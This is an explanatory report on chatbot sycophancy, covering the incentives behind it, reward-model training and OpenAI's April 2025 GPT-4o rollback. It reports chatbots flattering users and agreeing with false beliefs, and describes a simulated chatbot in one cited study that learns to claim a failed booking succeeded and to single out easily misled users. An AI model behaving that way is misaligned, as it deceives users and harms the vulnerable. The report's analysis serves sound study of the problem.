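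Personalised answers also make it harder to find the truth by consulting two sources. If two chatbots both tailor their answers to the lunch seller's hopes, both may leave out the $2 loss. The seller could avoid this by describing the plan as a competitor's and asking what is wrong with it. That takes only one more message, but people who are pleased with an answer may not think to send it.

Conversations with chatbots are also usually private, so, as Evans and colleagues warned, the experts who could correct a misleading answer may never see it. Klein and Leffler's assumption that all customers soon hear about bad quality is therefore much too optimistic for personal advice.

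But chatbots also do many jobs whose results users can check, whereas newspaper readers can rarely check what they read, such as a report from a distant war. A programmer can run a chatbot's code and see whether it works. If the programmer has misunderstood the problem and the chatbot goes along with the mistake, the program may fail within seconds. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's terms, the chance that the user discovers the error is close to 100%, so the seller gains little from a chatbot that agrees.

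The same subscription often covers both kinds of task, so the most profitable chatbot might be accurate about code and flattering about business plans. Vennemeyer and colleagues found far more excessive praise from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on moral questions than on chemistry questions, which fits this pattern. But a company could produce the same pattern without any commercial motive, because models are easier to train on questions that have an answer key.

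A user who catches a chatbot flattering them about a business plan may also stop trusting the code it writes. The more users generalise like this, the less a company gains from making its chatbot truthful only where users can check.

### Models of competition between AI companies

Economists have done little work on how competing companies would choose a level of sycophancy. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) identifies how competition affects the kinds of AI agents companies build as an important open question for economists. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) notes that economic theories of market dominance and entry remain largely unexplored for AI agents. Some recent models cover parts of the problem.

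*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) includes a formula for how sycophancy can keep people using an AI system that no longer fits their values:

*P*(use) = exp(−*γ*(1 − *s*)*D*²)

*D* is the distance between the user's values and the system's model of them, *γ* is how strongly users react to that distance, and *s* is a sycophancy index from 0 up to but not including 1. If *γD*² = 2, the probability that the user uses the system is about 14% with no sycophancy and about 82% with *s* = 0.9, even though the system fits the user's values no better.

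In the retention example, this corresponds to a lower catch rate. But the formula assumes that sycophancy hides the mismatch, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens in practice. It also takes *s* as given, and doesn't show whether a company would profit by raising *s* when users can switch to a competitor.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) models competition between AI providers whose goals all differ from the user's. It finds that competition can serve the user almost as well as a perfectly aligned AI would if the user's interests are close to some weighted average of the providers' interests. For example, suppose a user cares equally about income and free time. One company designs its AI to maximise users' income, and another designs its AI to maximise their free time. Neither company's goal matches the user's, but an equal mixture of the two does.

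The condition is easier to meet when providers differ, much as Mullainathan and Shleifer's careful reader benefits from newspapers with opposite slants. It is hard to meet if providers all want the same wrong thing. For example, if every company gained only from the time people spent chatting, no weighted average of their interests would give any weight to whether the lunch business made money.

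## How does user approval become model behaviour?

Training a chatbot takes far more judgements than a company could collect from people. Companies therefore gather a limited number of human ratings and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The chatbot then learns from these predictions.

### From comparisons to training

Suppose a chatbot writes two answers to the lunch seller. Answer A is "This is a brilliant plan" and answer B is "You lose $2 on every lunch". Someone picks the one they prefer. After many thousands of choices like this, on all sorts of questions, the company trains the reward model to give every answer a score. The usual method assumes the Bradley-Terry formula:

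*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)))

*P* is the probability that a person picks A, *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the two scores, and *e* is about 2.718. The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance of picking A, a lead of 1 point means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. If 73% of people pick "This is a brilliant plan" over the other reply, its score ends up 1 point higher, whether they picked it because it was right or because it was nice to hear.

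The company then trains the chatbot to get higher scores without straying too far from the model it started with. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains that, in the ideal case, this multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here *r* is the answer's score and *β* measures how strongly the training favours higher scores. Suppose the original model flatters the lunch seller 30% of the time, and flattering answers score 1 point more than honest ones. Training raises the rate to 54% if *β* is 1 and to 76% if *β* is 2. Flattery is much harder to train into a model that already gives the honest answer almost every time. If the original model flattered only 1% of the time, the rate would reach just 7% even with *β* at 2.

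Training can make honesty more common even when raters usually prefer flattery. Suppose they compare one flattering answer with ten honest ones that the model is equally likely to write. They prefer the flattering answer to each of nine honest ones 60% of the time, but the tenth explains the $2 loss so well that they prefer flattery to it only 1% of the time. Flattery wins 54% of the comparisons overall. In log-odds, though, it scores 0.4 points above each of the nine and 4.6 points below the tenth. The honest answers therefore have the higher average score, and training makes honesty more common.

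### When a company mixes its rewards

Companies usually combine several reward signals. Suppose a company gives user approval a weight of *w* and accuracy a weight of 1 − *w*, and the lunch seller's possible answers get these invented scores:

| Answer | Accuracy | Approval | Total if *w* = 0.4 | Total if *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Flattering | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

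The honest answer's total is 1.0 − 0.4*w* and the flattering answer's is 0.7 + 0.2*w*. The totals are equal at *w* = 0.5, and above that training favours the flattering answer. A small change in the weights near this point can therefore reverse which answer scores higher. OpenAI thought something similar had happened in its April 2025 update, when a new thumbs-up signal and other changes weakened the primary reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

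The threshold also depends on how well the company measures accuracy. If its grader misses part of the problem and gives the flattering answer 0.9 for accuracy, flattery wins once *w* exceeds 0.25. An evasive answer with no falsehoods might score 1.0 for accuracy and 0.8 for approval. It would beat the honest answer at any weight above zero, and the flattering one until *w* reached 0.75. A company that carefully penalises falsehoods may therefore train its chatbot to evade questions.

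### The early experiments

Perez and colleagues (2022) tested models by having an invented user introduce themselves before asking a question. One such user, quoted by Batzner and colleagues, was a 38-year-old PhD candidate in computer science at MIT. Perez's team counted it as sycophancy if the model's opinions changed to suit the user. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), they found that large models already agreed with users before any training on human feedback, and that this training neither increased the tendency nor removed it. This was evidence against the theory that human approval causes sycophancy. But when another researcher repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's models in 2023, the models that hadn't been trained on human feedback showed little or no sycophancy.

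In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed human ratings of 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train its models. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, then estimated how much each feature changed the probability that people preferred an answer. No effect exceeded about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. People also favoured truthful answers.

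They then tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. Each time, a user stated the misconception and the reward model scored several replies. A persuasive sycophantic reply outscored a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually beat the sycophantic reply, but lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The researchers made the test deliberately tough by selecting each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts. Still, the results suggest that "No. You lose $2 on every lunch" would do worse in training than an answer that goes through the sums.

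Human raters also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably on harder questions. These raters didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up, so they probably made some of their mistakes because they didn't recognise that a persuasive argument supported a false claim, rather than because they liked being agreed with.

Optimising for the reward model's scores had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the selected answers were less likely to repeat users' mistakes. During Claude 2's training, however, the model became more inclined to praise writing that users said they liked. Adding a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input made its choices less sycophantic, so Anthropic's data evidently contained enough information to produce better scores than the standard ones.

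### Training directly on users

The raters in Anthropic's dataset were paid. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) examines what would happen if a company instead trained on its users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues used language models to play the users and repeatedly retrained a chatbot on the simulated ratings.

In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users who heard about the error tended to give a thumbs down. The chatbot was well behaved at first, but within a few rounds it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drug use and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, which it learned to do.

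Not everyone is likely to reward such advice, so the researchers also tried making only 2% of users easily misled. The chatbot learned to recognise these people from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. An average across all users would largely hide a problem like this.

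The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety data made little difference to the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

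The experiment involved no real users, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. It shows that a model can learn during training to find and exploit a small group of users whose ratings reward harm. It remains unknown how many such users a real company has, or whether its other reward signals would protect them.

### What later work changed

The claim that human ratings favour agreement has held up, but newer results make it look weaker and more uneven. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study by researchers at Meta, distinguished agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong. They examined three sets of human choices and calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one:

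| Source of the choices | All claims | Valid factual claims | Mistaken moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid raters | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment, with raters in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

In Anthropic's data, which Sharma's team had also used, much of the preference for agreement came from cases where agreement was deserved. A reward model might still learn to favour agreement in general, even with people who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these choices, so they couldn't check.

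Higher stakes didn't consistently make people prefer correction. Among Anthropic's raters, the preference for agreement fell from 12.5% on low-stakes questions to 2.9% on high-stakes ones, but on Chatbot Arena it rose from 7.8% to 16.3%.

Shapira and colleagues tested finished reward models on questions in which the user held a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

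But human ratings can't be the whole explanation. Yao and colleagues tested 13 openly available models from five families, some before post-training (base models) and some after. All the base models shifted towards an answer that somebody in the question had endorsed, and a professor's endorsement moved them more than an unreliable stranger's. They had presumably picked this up from ordinary human writing. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every post-trained model gave in more often than the base model it came from. This difference may explain much of the earlier disagreement, since Perez's team had measured how often models deferred to a stated opinion, and others had measured how often they gave in when challenged.

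Models in the Tülu-3 family gave in most after the first stage of post-training, in which they imitate example answers. Training on preferences then made them give in less. In the OLMo-2 family, models gave in more after every stage. These were fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the largest commercial chatbots may behave differently.

Replacing human raters with AI models doesn't necessarily help either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained versions of a small model with 20 such sets of instructions, and others with 20 sets that favoured the opposite qualities. The first group of models wrongly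 agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the second. The researchers had chosen qualities likely to cause trouble, however, and when qualities were chosen at random, some increased wrongful agreement and others reduced it.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct fix, subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example where flattery started at 30% and scored 1 point too many, a penalty of 1 point would keep it at 30%. Training would no longer make the chatbot more sycophantic, though it wouldn't remove the sycophancy already there. They derived the smallest penalty that would work but didn't train a model with it. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a similar penalty did reduce sycophancy. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which could be hard when an answer is evasive, like the one given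 to the lunch seller.

### Votes on public leaderboards

Approval can also influence companies through public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site also uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but it scores each model instead of each answer. The press and the AI industry follow the ranking closely, so a high place is valuable publicity.

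Voters respond to presentation as well as content. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that started the site, published a way to correct for this. The method, described by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, adds style to the formula:

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub> + *γz*)))

For length, *z* is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so a 20-word difference counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 words (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 words (0.02). The votes determine *γ*, the advantage that length brings, and *r* then measures a model's strength apart from its style. The method treats headings, bold text and lists in the same way, but length mattered most. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

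The site's operator, now called Arena, later added emojis and tone to its analysis of votes. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some people ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Voters seem to like expressive answers, which isn't the same as wanting agreement.

In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, on LMArena's leaderboard. It came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users soon noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests and tightened its rules. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model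 to optimize for human preference". The standard version ranked 32nd when The Decoder (2025) checked a few days later, although many models had similar scores.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had also tested 27 versions privately before the launch. Choosing the highest-scoring version would help a company even if all its versions were equally good. If chance alone spread their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 would on average score about 20 points too high. The paper also found that training on Arena data could raise a model's win rate on a test of similar questions from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

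The Maverick episode is good evidence that a company will tune a model to win votes when votes bring publicity. It is weaker evidence about what customers want, since Meta released a plainer model to them. Style correction adjusts for length, formatting and tone, but has no term for whether an answer sides with a user who is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Arena voters strongly prefer this kind of agreement on moral questions.

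### Imperfect training or a commercial choice?

Some sycophancy would arise even at an organisation with nothing to sell. The Allen Institute for AI, which made OLMo-2, is a non-profit and had no subscribers to keep happy. Yet when a user suggested a wrong answer after OLMo-2 had given the right one, its post-trained versions switched to the wrong answer every time, even on the 20% of questions where they had been most confident. The institute could still have passed on habits from commercial chatbots if it used their answers as training examples.

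Commercial motives matter more when a company decides whose approval to use. Expert raters who have time to check facts are expensive. Williams and colleagues point out that user feedback is free, that satisfied users may use the product more, and that the feedback helps a company to personalise its chatbot. But user feedback also makes flattery easier to learn. A chatbot usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general, whereas it often has a lot of information about its user and can learn to flatter that user in particular.

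Shapira and colleagues suspect that ratings are most biased when people judge answers to their own questions, because someone who holds a mistaken belief tends to see agreement with it as correct. Arena voters preferred answers that agreed with mistaken moral claims, which fits this suspicion, but the three datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions.

In the mixed-reward example, flattery could earn the higher reward because the accuracy grader missed the $2 loss. That is a technical failure, and even a company that cared only about profit might want to fix it. Flattery could also earn the higher reward because the company raised the weight on approval from 0.4 to 0.6 after seeing that users came back more often. In that case the accuracy score was right and the company chose to count it for less. It is harder to separate technical failure from company choice when a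 company could build a better grader but decides that it isn't worth the money.

Some commercial decisions make models agree with users more, without further training. Many chatbots keep notes about their users to make answers more personal. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, all 14 models they tested wrongly agreed more often, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6.

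The models differed even more without a profile, with rates of wrongful agreement from 0.2% to 47.9%. Some of that gap probably reflects the models' size and age. But most were commercial models from companies competing for many of the same customers, so neither human feedback nor competition seems to force every company to the same level of sycophancy.

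## What does the April 2025 ChatGPT rollback show?

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. The episode could be taken as evidence that the market rewards flattery, since test users had preferred the new version, or that it punishes flattery, since users revolted within days. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added much of the inside story, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

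### How usage became a measure of success

Before ChatGPT, people at OpenAI cared mainly about whether their demonstrations impressed others. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, joined in 2022 to help develop products that would make money. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley said this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure.

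An OpenAI spokesperson said the company tracks whether users come back to ChatGPT, since a returning user shows that it is useful. People often do return to a chatbot because it is useful, but they may also return because it praises them, and the return rate doesn't show which reason applies.

OpenAI was also training its models on users' choices. In the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy partly to this practice. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO, according to a passage quoted in ziyunli's notes on the report. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two answers to the same question and recorded which they preferred. OpenAI then trained GPT-4o on those preferences.

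Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they greatly increased the number of people who used ChatGPT each day. One person who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that it was "like a 'wow' bump". Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

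This suggests that users came back for something other than better reasoning. They may have wanted agreement, or answers that were clearer, livelier or warmer. Still, OpenAI had learned that it could attract more use by training on approval, even when its models' scores on ability tests barely changed.

### How OpenAI chose the update

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They picked a handful that scored well on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested these with some users. One version, which staff called HH, stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI was vaguer, writing that the small number of people who tried the model seemed to like it.

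Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team said that HH felt off. It did too much to keep conversations going, and it validated users in over-the-top language.

OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its pre-launch checks, although its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, said they should not be sycophantic, and Anthropic had developed a test in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores and happy test users against the impressions of a few experienced staff. It launched HH and later said it did so because of the positive signals from users.

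It isn't clear how specific the staff's warning was. OpenAI said its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the New York Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the formal test results didn't include that discussion.

The launch is stronger evidence about commercial incentives if OpenAI overruled a clear warning about flattery, because that would mean it was more willing to accept flattery in exchange for higher usage. OpenAI may just have misjudged its product if the warning was only a vague feeling of unease.

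### Release and withdrawal

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), the company published no new benchmark scores because it considered the improvements hard to measure. At launch, HH was available only in ChatGPT and not to developers who build products on OpenAI's models, so the reaction is weak evidence of what those business customers wanted.

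Less than ten minutes after Altman's announcement, a user complained that ChatGPT had been feeling "very yes-man like lately", according to a news report republished by techyes. Altman replied, "yeah it glazes too much" (slang for excessive praise), and promised a fix.

Over the weekend, people posted many more examples. ChatGPT told someone that a café serving soggy cereal "has potential". In a screenshot described by Fortune, it enthusiastically encouraged a user who claimed to feel like "god" and a "prophet". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who said they had stopped taking their medication and could hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

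By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives along with the user's messages. The rollback to an earlier version of GPT-4o began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

The restored version, which staff called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, described it as having "more balanced behavior". But Altman had just written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", which implies that GG was too sycophantic as well. A Wall Street Journal report, republished by To Vima as *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, also says that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

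OpenAI could have gone back further, but it kept GG because that version was better than earlier ones at maths, science and coding. The choice suggests that OpenAI was prepared to tolerate some flattery to keep those gains.

### What went wrong in training?

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, better memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account of the diagnosis, OpenAI had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

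The earlier example of mixed rewards shows how changes that seem harmless individually can cause trouble together. In that example, training favoured the flattering answer once user approval had more than half of the total weight. Suppose approval starts with a weight of 0.40, and three changes each have the same effect as adding 0.04. With any two of the changes, the weight is 0.48 and training still favours the honest answer, but with all three it is 0.52 and training favours the flattering one. Staff who tested each change separately would not see this reversal.

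The thumbs signal may also encourage flattery more than the comparisons used in LUPO. A lunch seller who sees "This is a brilliant plan" next to "You lose $2 on every lunch" might notice that the first answer ignores the price, but a seller who sees only the praise has no such reminder and may give it a thumbs up. OpenAI had already been training GPT-4o on user comparisons, though, so the April update increased the influence of approval rather than introducing it. That would help explain why GG was sycophantic too.

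Training may not have been the only cause. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published what he said were ChatGPT's hidden instructions from before and after the rollback. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the earlier instructions were to match the user's "vibe" and tone, while the later ones were to be direct and avoid flattery. Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, also said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

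OpenAI said changing the instructions quickly reduced much of the harm, so a few sentences in them may have caused much of the flattery. The company didn't say in either post whether people in the A/B test used HH with the same instructions. If they didn't, the product they liked may have been less flattering than the one everyone else received.

### Did the market reward flattery?

The A/B test is the best evidence that commercial incentives favored the more agreeable model. HH, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI later rolled back, did well in the test, and OpenAI released it despite its own specialists' doubts. This is strong evidence about how OpenAI made decisions in April 2025.

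The rollback is weaker evidence about what users wanted. The versions that OpenAI compared differed in many ways, so people may have liked HH partly for its memory or how well it identified what they needed. OpenAI didn't report how large HH's advantage was, how many people took part or how long the test lasted. Users who came back more often also didn't necessarily pay.

An average can also hide a minority who strongly dislike a product. Suppose HH made 6% of users come back more often and drove 1% away. It would do well in an A/B test. But OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time, so 1% would be 5 million people. If only one in a thousand of them complained online, there would be 5,000 complaints. Test users could therefore have liked HH on average even though it caused an outcry on release. These percentages are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.

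People in the test also saw only their own conversations, whereas after the release they could compare screenshots. Someone might believe ChatGPT when it calls them a genius, until they see that it says this to everyone. Goldman, a reporter at Fortune, similarly described enjoying ChatGPT's feedback on an outline, which called her material "a game-changer" and praised her "great instincts", until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

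Her reaction fits the economists' point that customers judge a source by its answers. Praise from a chatbot that praises everything contains no information, but users can't tell this until they see it praise some bad ideas. Public screenshots made that easy with HH, but they would help much less with a chatbot that flattered people only when their ideas were plausible.

### Did the market punish it?

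The people who complained weren't a representative sample of customers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call them OpenAI's "most vocal users". Many posted on X and Reddit, and some were baiting the chatbot for fun. One user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realised. Someone who asks this for fun isn't necessarily about to cancel a subscription.

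*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. About 89,000 people wrote them over three years, less than 0.02% of the number who used ChatGPT in a single week in April 2025. Reddit users are also more likely to be young, educated and male than the general population.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that users punish milder flattery. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, and about becoming emotionally attached to it, became more common almost as soon as GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Dai and colleagues developed a monitoring method that could have detected the trend by October 2024. But GPT-4o's behaviour wasn't widely debated in public until HH was released, almost a year after the model's launch. The posts show that people were growing closer to GPT-4o for months without a comparable outcry, though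 they don't measure how much flattery people would accept, because emotional support isn't the same as sycophancy.

Some users liked the agreeable behaviour that others mocked. In March 2025, before the April update, Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. After the company later made ChatGPT less of a "yes man", some people asked for the old behaviour back, Altman said in an interview covered in Windows Central's *Sam Altman says users need ChatGPT to be a yes man*. Some told him that they had never had anyone support them before.

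The figures OpenAI made public show no loss of users or revenue. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT rockets to 700M weekly users ahead of GPT-5 launch* reports that weekly users rose from 500 million at the end of March to 700 million in early August. Annual recurring revenue, which projects current subscriptions over a full year, grew from $10 billion in June to $13 billion in July, according to Beebom's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, That's 9% of World Population*.

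But ChatGPT could easily have lost users without the loss showing in these figures. It gained an average of about 11 million weekly users each week over that period, so if 5 million people had left, it would have replaced them in about three days. Someone who used ChatGPT on Thursday and quit on Saturday would still count as a user for that week. Beebom attributes much of the growth to a new image generator, which became hugely popular that spring for making pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Growth during these months therefore doesn't show that people liked the flattery, or even that they didn't mind it.

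OpenAI monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals for two days before it acted, but it didn't report whether usage rose or fell. It is therefore unclear whether people used ChatGPT less because of the update, or whether OpenAI gave up some usage to protect its reputation or its users.

Concern for its reputation seems to have influenced OpenAI's response. Software developer Simon Willison wrote that several journalists had already contacted him about the story, and he thought it notable that OpenAI had addressed the problem on its news site (Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). Bad publicity can drive customers away later, so a company that acts to avoid it may still be responding to the market. This pressure works best when the flattery is blatant enough to make people laugh or worry. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that a company trying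 to train sycophancy away might instead teach a model to avoid it only "when it'll be obvious".

### What can a few days reveal about long-run demand?

A short A/B test would count the lunch seller's extra visits to ChatGPT but miss a subscription cancelled months later, after the business lost money. The public release was also too short to show whether people would have got used to the praise, come to depend on it or stopped using ChatGPT.

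In the earlier subscription example, flattery was profitable only if fewer than about 3.2% of subscribers noticed it each month. The speed of the complaints suggests that many people would have noticed HH's flattery, at least among those who follow AI news. The episode provides no estimate for GG, which flattered less obviously and remained the default model for months.

The rollback also didn't let users choose between flattery and candour, because OpenAI replaced a very sycophantic model with a somewhat less sycophantic one. The reaction to HH fits the possibility, raised by Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, that people want only some validation. But it is equally possible that users would have preferred a much franker chatbot if OpenAI had offered one that was just as good at coding.

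A more informative experiment would give people versions of a chatbot that were equally capable and warm but differed in how readily they agreed with mistakes, then track subscriptions and usage for at least several months. This would separate the effect of agreement from the effects of memory, novelty and publicity, though it would still miss customers who never learned that they had received bad advice.

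### What did OpenAI promise?

Across its two posts, OpenAI promised to change both how it trained ChatGPT and how it decided what to release:

- **Blocking launches:** It would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (made-up information) as reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B results looked good.
- **Testing:** It would add sycophancy tests to its checks before launch, improve its other tests and A/B experiments, and measure more carefully whether models followed the Model Spec.
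- **Human judgement:** It would give more weight to staff who tried the models themselves. In some cases, users who volunteered would also try an update in an "alpha" phase before its release.
- **Training:** It would change how it collected and used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It would also adjust its training methods and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, and strengthen safeguards for honesty.
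- **Choice:** Users would be able to pick from several default personalities and adjust ChatGPT's behaviour with feedback during a conversation. The company would also explore ways for the public to influence the defaults.
- **Communication:** It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The promise to block launches most directly addresses the decision that went wrong in April. It would let the Model Behavior team's concerns outweigh a rise in daily visits. Keeping the promise could reduce how much people use ChatGPT, at least in the short run, so it would make OpenAI's decisions depend less on usage.

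The plan to weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily would help only when users discovered a mistake and blamed ChatGPT for it. Offering several personalities could serve people who want blunt criticism, but it could also help others choose a chatbot that agrees with them.

Outsiders had little way to check whether OpenAI did what it had promised. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published only general summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone independent to verify them. OpenAI also hadn't promised to stop training on user feedback. Schechner and colleagues reported that Altman told employees in December 2025 to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals".

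## Did chatbots become less agreeable after the rollback?

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, was much less sycophantic by OpenAI's own measures. Many users complained that it was cold, and OpenAI spent much of the next year trying to make ChatGPT pleasant to talk to without bringing back the flattery.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-5 to flatter less

During the April rollback, OpenAI quickly reduced the flattery by changing ChatGPT's hidden instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, notes that such instructions are easy to change but affect answers less than post-training does. The company therefore trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. It scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, and used the scores as a reward signal.

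OpenAI tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on a fixed set of messages that might draw out a sycophantic response. The latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, and its slower reasoning model scored 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with GPT-4o. The comparison was with that summer's GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn in April, so this improvement came on top of the rollback.

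These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. OpenAI didn't explain what a score of 0.145 looks like in actual answers. It also trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score it designed, so the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the company's grader detects. If the grader mainly checked for praise and open agreement, the evasive answer to the lunch seller could get a perfect score.

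Groups outside OpenAI also found improvements, but they tested how models handle mental health problems, and a model could get better at that while still praising mediocre business plans. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT lab that had previously worked with OpenAI found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated mental health crises but still struggled when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

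### Did users reject a more honest chatbot?

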